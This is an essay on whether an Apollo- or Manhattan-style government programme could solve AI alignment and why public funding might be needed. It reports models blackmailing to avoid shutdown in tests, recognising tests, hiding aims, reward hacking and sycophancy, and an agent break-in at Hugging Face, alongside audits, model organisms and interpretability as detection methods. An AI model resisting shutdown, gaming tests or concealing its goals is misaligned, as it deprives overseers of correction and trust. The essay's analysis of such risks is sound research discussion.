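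The Manhattan Project succeeded even though its science was immature by ordinary standards. In 1942 physicists had known about fission for less than four years and plutonium for even less time, and nobody produced a self-sustaining chain reaction until that December. But they could calculate roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and what would happen if they had it. They lacked a way to make the material, but they could tell within months whether a given machine was making any. Science is mature in the sense relevant here when researchers have a theory good enough to show that their goal is possible and to tell whether they are getting closer to it. Cancer researchers in 1971 and the researchers who set out to simulate the brain had no such theory.

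The Fifth Generation project shows that a programme can have a testable goal and still not deliver what its funder wants. Its engineers could measure logical inferences per second, and they made good progress on that measure. But the ministry wanted useful computers that would put Japan ahead, and faster inference contributed little to either aim. Researchers in almost any programme can find something to measure, but in the Moon programme NASA could directly check whether it had achieved what Kennedy asked for.

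### Learning only from the winners

Wellerstein found someone calling for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes including AIDS, fusion power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. People take famous successes as their models, not failures such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. This distorts the lessons they draw, because a feature that every famous success shares may be just as common among the failures. For example, Kennedy set a deadline for the Moon landing, but the synthetic fuels programme had two deadlines, and the Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project had ten years each.

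A better method is to compare each success with a similar programme that failed. Apollo can be compared with the Soviet N1 moon rocket, and Operation Warp Speed with the search for an HIV vaccine, which the US government has funded since the 1980s. In 1997 President Clinton recalled Kennedy's promise of a moon landing and set a target of ten years for developing an HIV vaccine. Researchers have tried many vaccines of several types, and a large trial can show clearly whether one works, but after four decades of support there is still no vaccine. HIV mutates very fast and hides in the body's own cells. Most people recover from Covid-19 without a vaccine, but hardly anyone clears HIV naturally, so researchers have almost no examples of successful immunity to copy.

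Advance orders and parallel trials, as used in Operation Warp Speed, can produce a vaccine in a year when the biology is favourable. The comparison with HIV suggests that good management shortened the development of Covid-19 vaccines from several years to one, but could not have made up for missing knowledge.

Cohen and Noll did not choose programmes for their fame, so their sample is less flattering than the usual one. Even so, its one clear success in six is a poor estimate of the odds for a new mission programme, because they looked only at technologies that had to survive in a market, which the Moon landing did not. In *Technology Policy and Global Warming*, a reply to Mowery and his co-authors, Hargadon (2010) argues that the precedents people pick shape how much they decide to invest and in which technologies. An official who starts from Apollo will tend to look for one large project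 and a deadline, while one who starts from agricultural research will think of many small grants and advice to farmers.

Even a clear success is hard to value, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Celera might have sequenced the human genome without the public project, though it relied partly on public data and planned to charge for access. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* argues that large government research programmes differ too much to treat as one class, and recommends studying each separately. Economists have had some success measuring how wartime and space research affected later industry, but those effects don't show whether a programme reached its own goal.

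All of this makes it risky to predict success from a checklist, particularly when the people who fill it in also want the money. Expert opposition is not a reliable warning either. Many biologists opposed the Human Genome Project in 1990, but it succeeded. They mostly complained that the work was dull and would take money from better research, and few doubted that laboratories could read the DNA. By contrast, Spiegelman's objection to the war on cancer, like that of many neuroscientists to the brain simulation, was that nobody knew how to do what the programme promised.

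## Is alignment the kind of problem that a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme could solve?

Critics could object to a large state programme for alignment on the same grounds that Spiegelman objected to the war on cancer. But the people who have invoked the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed for AI want quite different things, and only some of them are aiming for alignment.

### Four proposals with famous names

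The best-known proposal of this kind is for building AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts a programme for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence first among its ten key recommendations. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a priority rating that moves orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation does not mention safety. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledges the risks but says he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese. Such a programme could fully achieve its goal without making any progress on alignment.

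Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes a joint venture of the leading AI companies, with safety as its main purpose, under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as NIST. The companies would have to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and work together on alignment. The rules would have tiers, like those for biology laboratories. Companies could carry on freely with products based on existing models. Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the best available, would need safety tests and outside audits. Companies could do the largest training runs only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous system could not escape. Outside scientists would also get to study the inner workings of large models.

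Hammond also wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies can justify commercially, including some that may be dangerous, to see how they fail years before anyone sells them. This looked affordable in 2023, when he put the cost of training GPT-4 at $200 million at most and thought several billion dollars would take the government well beyond it. Training costs have risen a great deal since. Chessen and Martell wrote in 2025 that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, which is several times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. If that is roughly right, the government can no longer get ahead of the companies cheaply. The secure testing and interpretability research in Hammond's plan would still be useful without that lead.

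Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo as a model. They think a secret military project would lose the public's trust, as nuclear power did through its association with bombs, and that AI has too many uses to suit a project built around one weapon. Their programme would be open like Apollo, but it lacks the single goal that made Apollo manageable. It has seven aims, as many as the 2009 energy bill had: spreading AI through the economy, civilian applications, research that companies neglect, safety and security, national data collections, more electricity, and diplomacy with China. Alignment would therefore have to compete for funding with other projects, such as power stations.

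In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes building an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one. He accepts that the government cannot run the project itself, because nearly all the leading researchers work for a few private companies. Instead, the government would set definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, protect the companies from spies and fund a few risky projects. Laye is certain that this would succeed within a year. His plan leaves out Warp Speed's most distinctive feature, the advance orders, and never mentions alignment. An automated researcher might speed up alignment work, but it would also speed up the rest of AI research.

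### How hard might alignment be?

Whether a big programme makes sense for alignment depends heavily on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, drew a scale of how hard it might be, running from trivial through steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check, and it has been unsolved since 1971.

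*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay from an online forum for AI safety researchers, tries to quantify the marks. Its figures, in the table below, come largely from asking chatbots for rough estimates, so they are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. They also include only safety work for steam engines, but all of rocketry for Apollo.

| Mark on the scale | What alignment would need | Effort in the comparison case (person-years) | What a large programme could add |
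|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Methods that developers already have | – | Very little |
| Steam engine | Decades of fixes and inspection | 15,000–30,000 | Faster fixes, more inspectors |
| Apollo | A huge, organised engineering effort | 3.3–3.7 million | A great deal |
| P versus NP | Ideas that few people are able to work on | 6,000–60,000, if anyone ever solves it | Little at first |
| Impossible | No method exists | – | Evidence for stopping |

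The estimate for P versus NP is a guess, since nobody has solved the problem, but it is in the same range as the estimate for steam engine safety and far below the one for Apollo. Beyond Apollo, then, the scale measures how little money helps rather than how much work is needed. A government could hire 400,000 people to build a Moon rocket but not to prove a deep theorem, because too few people are capable of it.

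A large programme is therefore most useful if alignment is of intermediate difficulty. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes much the same argument using three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than people, and the best use of research is to show this convincingly so that governments can stop such systems from being developed. Safety research matters most in the intermediate scenario, where alignment takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort but that effort can succeed.

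The value of a large programme can depend heavily on how likely the Apollo level is, the middle of Olah's five levels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks all five are equally likely and that a large programme would raise the chance of solving alignment in time by 30 percentage points at the Apollo level, 5 at the steam engine level, 2 at the P versus NP level, 1 at the trivial level and none if the problem is impossible. Overall, the programme would raise the chance by 7.6 points, 6 of them from the Apollo level. If she halved the probability of the Apollo level and spread the difference evenly over the other four, the gain would fall to 4.8 points.

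Governments would still have work to do at the steam engine level, but it would not look much like Apollo. By the essay's estimate, boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the work on steam engine safety, and research for much less. If alignment is like that, public money would do more good in an office such as CAISI than in a giant laboratory.

### Where researchers place it

Some researchers now place alignment near the easy end. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment research. He thinks current methods will be enough. Models start with a fair grasp of human values because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. Each new model is also only a little better than the last, so developers can learn from many failures. In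 January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* places the difficulty of alignment between that of the steam engine and that of Apollo. The essay estimates that people have put roughly 10,000 person-years into alignment and AI safety since 2001, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. This implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, at most about 3 per cent of the essay's figure for Apollo. If these estimates are right, they strongly support a much larger field but give little support for spending on Apollo's scale.

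Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he would place the problem at the trivial or steam engine level and expect them to succeed. But he expects two harder problems. People will have to oversee systems that do things too complex for them to follow, and make sure that a model that behaves well where they can check does so for reasons that still hold where they can't.

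Early in 2024, Hubinger gave rough odds that each of three kinds of training would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He gave 5–10 per cent to the initial training on text, and has since lowered this to 1–5 per cent. He gave 10–15 per cent to the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results and may accidentally bring out a harmful character it has learned to imitate. He gave 20–25 per cent to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. A model that gets better at such tasks may learn to gather money and influence, and to hide its aims so that further training does not change them. Hubinger thinks developers have done too little of this training so far to learn much about the danger.

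A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that today's models are already good evidence about the hard parts, because they show that an intelligent system need not pursue a goal ruthlessly. The commenter doubts that reinforcement learning will ever change models enough to undo this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, compared the problem with rockets and space probes years before Olah drew his scale. Its researchers meant the comparison as a warning. A rocket engine is under so much stress that a small flaw can destroy it, and engineers cannot reach a space probe to repair it after launch. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a dialogue set in a world where people are building ever more powerful rockets but have not discovered Newton's mechanics, so nobody knows where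 to point one to reach the Moon. Spiegelman had made almost the same comparison about cancer.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of MIRI says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the parts of the problem he considers central, above all how to aim a highly capable system at any chosen goal. He denies that he thinks the technical problem is extraordinarily difficult. If he is right, a programme that made the existing field ten times larger without changing its research priorities would neglect most of the important work.

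Optimists and pessimists agree more than these positions suggest. Leading researchers on both sides accept that developers are doing well with models whose work people can still check, and that this could change once models do work that people can't check. They disagree about how much of this success will carry over. The hopeful view also depends partly on funding. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent, but only with international coordination and significant investment in safety. He expects the risk to depend heavily on how hard people try.

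### Is there a settled theory?

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the Manhattan Project's rough calculation of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. They cannot show that people can reliably control a system more capable than themselves, and Anthropic's pessimistic scenario is that this is impossible.

Researchers also find it hard to predict what a given kind of training will do. Hubinger says the field still needs a science of generalisation, meaning an understanding of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. By contrast, researchers have known since about 2020 how a language model's general performance improves as developers add data and computing power, so companies can plan large investments in capability around those regularities. Governments have no similarly dependable way to predict how much another billion dollars would improve alignment.

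In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, writes that his team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. He says they don't really know why it went badly. Unexplained setbacks like this are normal in research, but they are a serious problem for a programme manager with a deadline.

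Engineers have sometimes made machines much safer without a complete theory. For example, they fitted safety valves to boilers long before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Alignment methods have improved in the same practical way, and Leike reports that simple changes to a model's training data and rewards often have large effects. This progress supports steady funding for experiments, but it does not give a government a design to build like the one NASA had once it chose how to land on the Moon.

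### Can anyone tell whether it has worked?

Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment at the start of 2026 was an automated audit. Researchers give one AI system, the auditor, a scenario such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another model grades the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May 2025, when it released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and November 2025, when it released Opus 4.5. Leike rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Earlier models had often been willing to blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down, but Anthropic's new models almost never did so from September 2025 on.

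A model may do well on a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Leike's team looked for this in Opus 4.5 by examining the model's internal workings. They found and removed a set of training data that made the model much more likely to notice tests. The final model noticed tests much less often and also misbehaved much less. If good scores came only from noticing tests, one would expect it to have misbehaved more. Leike concludes that test awareness had some effect but explains little of the improvement. This evidence is useful, but it comes from a company assessing its own products, and Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

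Good audits of single models are weak evidence about how hundreds of agents will behave together, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, had already written in March, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), that researchers had traditionally studied how a model behaves in an isolated conversation and now needed to monitor and align systems with vast numbers of agents.

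The break-in was at least detectable. By Hubinger's reasoning, failures that people can easily detect belong at the easier end of the scale, and he thinks it would be particularly embarrassing to fail there. He worries more about models that hide their aims well. Barak has a similar concern, although he sees no significant scheming in current models. He calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it lets developers use some models to monitor others. But if models did start to scheme, he thinks researchers would struggle even to measure alignment, because models already know a good deal about their situation. NASA did not have this problem when it tested rocket engines, because an engine cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour.

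Anthropic noted in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A run of good results in alignment tests is therefore less reassuring than it would be in a measles vaccine trial, where participants who catch the disease cannot hide it.

Dangerous but rare failures are hard to rule out even if models behave honestly in tests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to levels people accept from nuclear reactors. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Such testing would be very expensive for agents that work on a task for days.

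Researchers have two main ideas for better tests. The first is interpretability. Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at pretending to be aligned, but not clearly better at avoiding the thoughts that pretending involves, so researchers who can read its internal workings might still catch it. The second is to build "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, to see which methods find and fix the flaw. Model organisms come closest to the stands on which NASA fired its rocket stages, but they are useful only to the extent that the flaws researchers put in resemble those that arise on their own.

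### A target that moves

Kennedy's target stayed the same for eight years, but alignment researchers face a new generation of models every few months. Barak sees improvement on several measures but thinks alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models. He lists dishonesty, adversarial robustness, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) among the unsolved problems.

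A method that works on one generation of AI systems may also fail on a later one. Soares expects that at some point a system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not, which would break many of the safeguards that had worked until then. Hubinger describes a more gradual change, in which today's misaligned models often act like villains in stories about AI, whose threats are easy to spot, but a much more capable model could imitate what it expects a real superintelligent system to do and be far better at hiding that behaviour.

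Leike expects a smoother path, on which developers adjust their safeguards a little with each model. In his view, people need only build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and then let it work on aligning a superintelligent system. He thinks this is within reach because people can still read and judge research at their own level. This goal is much more definite than "solve alignment", and a programme could organise itself around it.

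Barak doubts that an automated alignment researcher could take over the problem. He thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments, and far more computing power for work on honesty, monitoring and following instructions, rather than just one clever idea. AI can help with this work, he argues, but companies will keep using models for riskier tasks in the meantime. Hubinger supports the plan to automate alignment research, but points out that people must first align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of the hard problems it was supposed to solve.

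A programme could also define its target by setting a standard, as the Human Genome Project did with its limit on errors. The genome stayed the same length while laboratories sequenced it, but AI models keep changing. An alignment standard for the models of 2027 might mean little for those of 2030, so the programme would have to keep raising it. This would make it more like aviation safety, which is never finished, than like Apollo.

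### Who would be the customer?

The US government bought the atomic bombs and the Moon rockets itself. It does not train frontier models, so most of what an alignment programme produced would have an effect only if frontier AI companies adopted it. A company might well leave out a method that made its model slower, more expensive or less helpful.

Getting alignment methods adopted is less difficult than getting energy or climate technology adopted, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and they have commercial reasons to want reliable products. Once a developer has aligned a model, every copy starts out aligned too. Research results could also be published for free, as the human genome was. But publishing a method would not make everyone use it, and Leike warns that it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but malicious version of his company's model.

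The government could also make itself the customer. Hammond's plan would do this partly by allowing companies to train the most dangerous models only under official supervision. The commission's plan would use contracts, and the government could demand evidence of alignment before it paid for artificial general intelligence. The commission did not ask for this, and Kuiken told Axios that it had largely left the details of the contracts to the executive branch.

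### The Manhattan Project also began with open questions

Advocates have a good reply to most of these doubts. When the Army took over the bomb project in 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, and when Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020, nobody knew whether any Covid-19 vaccine would work. Both programmes funded several approaches at once, so they could succeed even though some failed. If their managers had waited for a settled theory or a proven vaccine, they would have started much too late.

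Alignment has many possible approaches. Hubinger lists nine lines of research that he thinks the hard version of the problem needs, including interpretability, model organisms and control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a state project to build AGI give each research agenda its own team, because nobody yet knows which, if any, will succeed. Teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

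If six parallel research routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. The probability is lower if the routes tend to fail for the same reasons. Several alignment methods depend on people, or models that people trust, being able to judge a system's output, so they could all stop working at about the same time. A reader commenting on Leike's post warns that if researchers everywhere use the same few models to do their work, they may all make the same subtle mistakes, and nobody will be in a position to notice. Leike says Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code.

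Managers also need to be able to tell which route has worked. Groves could weigh the enriched uranium from each plant, and the managers of Warp Speed could compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The managers of an alignment programme could run six good teams and still not know which had succeeded, if the models had become good at passing tests whether or not they were aligned. This difficulty is probably a more serious weakness than an incomplete theory, which did not stop the Manhattan Project.

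The routes need not compete, though. The Oak Ridge plants eventually worked in series, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts that alignment will work similarly, with layers of imperfect precautions that together make a system safe enough, as in aviation and nuclear power. A programme based on this idea would not have to choose a single route, but its managers would still need to know whether the layers would fail together.

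The Manhattan Project received large sums only after calculations had shown that a bomb was feasible, which suggests an order for spending on alignment. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly makes assessing the difficulty of alignment her first priority. She would track, for example, whether methods for reducing deception keep working as models grow, and would keep open the option of abandoning the race if they don't. An alignment programme could likewise start by funding better tests, and commit larger sums once one team could reliably use them to find flaws that another team had hidden in a model, and could still do so with more capable models.

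## Why should government pay when AI companies are so rich?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest $725 billion in 2026. That is more than ten times the Apollo program's average annual cost, scaled to the size of today's economy. Taxpayers could fairly ask why they should fund research that these companies need and can easily afford.

Economists usually answer that being rich lets a company pay for safety research but doesn't increase what the company gains from it. Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, of which the company itself would have suffered only $50 million. The project's benefit to the world is ten times its cost, but the company would lose $50 million by funding it, however rich it is.

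### The argument from Nelson and Arrow

Richard Nelson applied this reasoning to basic science in a 1959 article. Nobody can predict where basic research will prove useful, so much of the benefit goes to companies in other industries. Only a company with many different products can expect to use a good part of what its scientists discover.

Three years later, the economist Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to research of all kinds. His *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons why companies in a free market do too little of it. Research is risky, and nobody will fully insure a company against failure. The inventor can keep only part of the value, because rivals learn from the product or hire away the staff. And knowledge costs almost nothing to copy, so ideally everyone would use it for free, but then the inventor would have no reward.

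Very wealthy companies can mostly absorb the risk that research fails. Arrow noted that a large corporation with many small projects insures itself, though imperfectly. Alphabet can afford a hundred failed experiments, but it can't charge the public for preventing an accident.

When research benefits people who didn't pay for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) explains that other companies can "free-ride" on a discovery. Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. Such results are also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and by then they don't need to pay for it.

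In *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, Garber and Romer describe two basic tools governments can use to encourage research: subsidies and stronger property rights, such as patents. Patents suit alignment badly because they reward inventors by letting them charge other people or shut them out, while the public would want every developer to use a method that made AI safer.

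Arrow also showed that a company's existing profits can weaken its reason to invent. Suppose a product costs $60 to make, an invention would cut that to $50, and the number of units sold is 100 minus the price in dollars. A monopolist would charge $80 before the invention and $75 after it, and its profit would rise from $400 to $625, a gain of $225. If many companies competed to make the product, an outside inventor could charge them a royalty of $10 on each of the 40 units they sold, and collect $400. The invention would be worth $450 to society if everyone could use it free. But frontier AI companies compete hard, and Arrow treated a temporary lead as closer to competition than to monopoly, so spillovers matter much more for them than this effect does.

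Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, argued in a 1996 book that science would do better without government support. Nelson reviewed the book in "A Science Funding Contrarian" (*Issues in Science and Technology*) and thought Kealey had read the history widely but selectively. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of government support for computing, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public funding but concludes from the evidence that companies alone would do too little research.

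Nelson came to think the original argument was too simple. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he regrets having assumed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. He had since studied the invention of the transistor at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where a team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. William Shockley then developed new theory to explain it and won a Nobel Prize. Alignment researchers often learn general principles in a similar way, by investigating why a commercial model did something odd.

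Bell Labs is the best example of a rich company paying for research that benefited everyone. But its parent company, AT&T, had a regulated monopoly and could recover the cost through telephone bills. Even then, AT&T's patents held other inventors back. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge, and economists who studied the settlement found that the number of later inventions building on those patents rose by about 17 per cent.

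### What companies will and won't pay for

Companies readily fix failures that customers notice. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Jam Kraprayoon (2025) gives the examples of chatbots that provide bad customer service and self-driving cars that crash. Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect work with a less immediate return, such as costly research into why models develop unexpected abilities, and defences against theft or sabotage by foreign governments, which may take years to build.

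Kraprayoon also expects companies to neglect failures that arise when many agents interact, because it may be unclear who is liable. In the break-in at Hugging Face, all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so there was little doubt who was responsible. If 700 agents from five companies had joined in, each company could have blamed the other four, and none would have had much reason to pay for research on preventing another attack.

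DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), an announcement of a new research programme, makes a similar claim about national security. DARPA argues that many of the most important problems remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use, and it names interpretability, control and adversarial robustness as priorities. An agency about to fund such work has an interest in calling it neglected. But DARPA drew up its list with frontier AI companies, which could have objected if they were already dealing with these problems.

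Companies do fund some research of this sort. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic developed to translate a model's internal calculations into ordinary language. The method takes vast amounts of computing power, and Anthropic told its rivals about it. A company might do this because its founders care about safety, because openness attracts good researchers, or because it hopes to influence regulation. Arrow knew that motives other than profit were important in research. His argument implies that companies will do some of this research, but too little.

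It is hard to say how far companies' alignment spending falls short while they keep it private. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect that OpenAI devotes only a small share of its computing power to alignment, but they infer this from AI companies' habit of moving resources towards their most profitable uses, not from a measurement. They also quote an estimate that private investors put about $23,000 into AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data, but they concede that the two sums need not match.

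A company that can afford safety research may still avoid work that could delay or embarrass it. If a test late in development finds a dangerous ability in a new model, the company may have to postpone the launch while a rival goes ahead. In the early 1980s, two psychologists at Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company had plenty of money for research, but it stopped them from publishing and closed their laboratory in 1984.

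AI companies have been more open than that so far. Anthropic, for example, published the tests in which its models resorted to blackmail. Companies may become less open as the findings become more expensive to act on. Public money doesn't guarantee openness either, since CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The people who run such tests need access to the models and the freedom to publish, whoever pays their salaries.

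### Does alignment pay for itself?

The strongest argument against public funding is that companies will fund alignment anyway, because a reliable AI system is a better product. The history of chatbots supports this well. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained on human ratings to answers from an ordinary version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The technique had come out of alignment research, and companies adopted it because it helped sell their products. If all alignment work were like this, public grants would mostly pay for work that companies were about to do themselves.

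But customers reward what they like, which isn't always good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up ratings. It corrected the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious and people made fun of it. Hubinger worries most about a model that hides its aims, and customers can't complain about that because they wouldn't notice it. The commercial argument is therefore convincing for flaws that show up in ordinary use and much weaker for the rest.

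OpenAI itself thinks outsiders should do some of the research on alignment. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British scheme for independent research that has grown to more than £27 million with the help of such gifts. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It mentions cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. OpenAI also wants some researchers to pursue ideas unrelated to its own, in case today's main methods stop working as models improve.

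This last reason fits Arrow's analysis well. He recommended starting with a wide variety of studies when nobody knows which line of research is best, then dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in. A single company tends to build on the methods it already uses, and it has little reason to pay for an alternative that would mainly be useful if those methods failed everywhere. The size of the gift is also consistent with his analysis, since OpenAI's pledge to the Genesis Mission is about 27 times as large at list price.

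### What happened when governments paid

Economists have measured how public research funding affects private research, though not yet for AI safety. The effect is hard to measure mainly because governments tend to fund fields that already look promising. If economists simply compared fields with more and less funding, they would credit the money with progress that would have happened anyway. The best studies therefore use funding that was given for reasons unrelated to a field's promise.

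*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded research during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the office signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. It chose projects that would help win the war, with little regard for their commercial potential. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

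Gross and Sampat compared counties where the office had funded a large share of local patents in a given technology with counties where it had funded few or none. Before 1940, patenting in that technology had grown at the same pace in both groups. By 1970, the most heavily funded counties were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year in it than those without wartime money. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home of the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, produced more than ten times as many communications patents in 1965 as before the war.

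This growth came from new companies that started up or moved in, and from inventors learning from their neighbours, as well as from the wartime contractors. It did not depend on further government contracts. Some of the gain may have been drawn away from other counties. To check for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones, and found that patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50 per cent more in the United States. This comparison overstates the effect a little, since the war had done far more damage to British and French industry. Gross and Sampat warn that today's research system is larger and more global, so the same money might not have the same effect.

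*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether public money replaces private money. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and these changes affect aerospace companies far more than textile companies. The paper uses this pattern to isolate changes in public research funding that were unrelated to an industry's own prospects. Its data cover 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015.

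"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. Economists call this crowding in, as opposed to crowding out, in which public money replaces private spending. In American aerospace, about $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 brought in an estimated $1.9 billion from companies, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Companies in the same industry abroad also spent more on research.

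Applying those percentages to alignment would be a mistake. The public and charitable funding counted earlier totals about $185 million. If companies really spent $1 billion on safety research, the same rule would imply that an extra $18.5 million of outside money drew about $52 million from them, or $2.80 for each dollar. That is over four times the aerospace figure, only because outside funding of AI safety starts from such a low base. Crowding out is also more likely where researchers are scarce, since new money may then just raise their pay.

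Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research after the attacks of September 2001 added about 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They do not claim that defence research is the best way for a government to encourage innovation, because they did not compare it with other ways.

Medicine is a closer match for open, university-based research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay et al., 2019) uses a quirk in how the US National Institutes of Health award grants. Panels of scientists rank applications within a scientific field, but separate institutes, most of them responsible for particular diseases, pay for the grants. Two equally good applications can fare differently because one faced stronger competition in its panel, so some areas of research get extra money by luck.

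Azoulay and his co-authors then traced which drug and biotechnology patents drew on work in the lucky areas. Each additional $10 million in grants led to about 2.7 more patents by companies. Roughly half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grants were meant for. Nelson had predicted this kind of spillover in 1959, and a company that worked on only one disease would have had little use for it.

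Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley are less encouraging about the idea that research raises growth more than other public spending does. In *Moonshot* (2025), they used declassified American intelligence reports to work out which technologies the Soviet space programme was strong in, and therefore where NASA had most reason to spend. They compared counties whose industries already specialised in those technologies with other counties. Manufacturing output and employment in space-related industries grew faster where NASA's contractors did their research. But the effects were about as large as those of other government spending, so spending on roads, for example, might have helped local manufacturing as much.

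### What patents and growth leave out

These studies make it hard to argue that public research money usually just replaces private money, but they can't show that public funding makes anything safer. For example, the wartime research office also worked on DDT, a pesticide that protected soldiers from malaria and typhus. Judged by sales, jobs and new factories, DDT was a success until 1972, when the US government banned nearly all uses of it because it harmed wildlife.

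A good alignment method may not show up in such data, because researchers often publish methods without patenting them and the benefit is that an accident doesn't happen. Studies of ARPA-E grants and Air Force contracts have the same limitation, since they measure patents and private investment.

Crowding in could even be harmful in alignment research. Training on human ratings made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, and the money that followed went largely into making models more powerful. A public programme that drew in another billion dollars of private research would count as a success by Moretti and colleagues' standards, whether companies spent the money on alignment or on faster AI development. It would be more useful to know how many developers adopt a publicly funded method, and whether their models then fail less often than others. An agency could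 start collecting this information with its first grants.

### Sending the companies the bill

Even if companies spend too little on alignment research, taxpayers do not have to make up the shortfall. A government can choose the research and make the industry pay for it, or change the rules to give companies more reason to do the research themselves.

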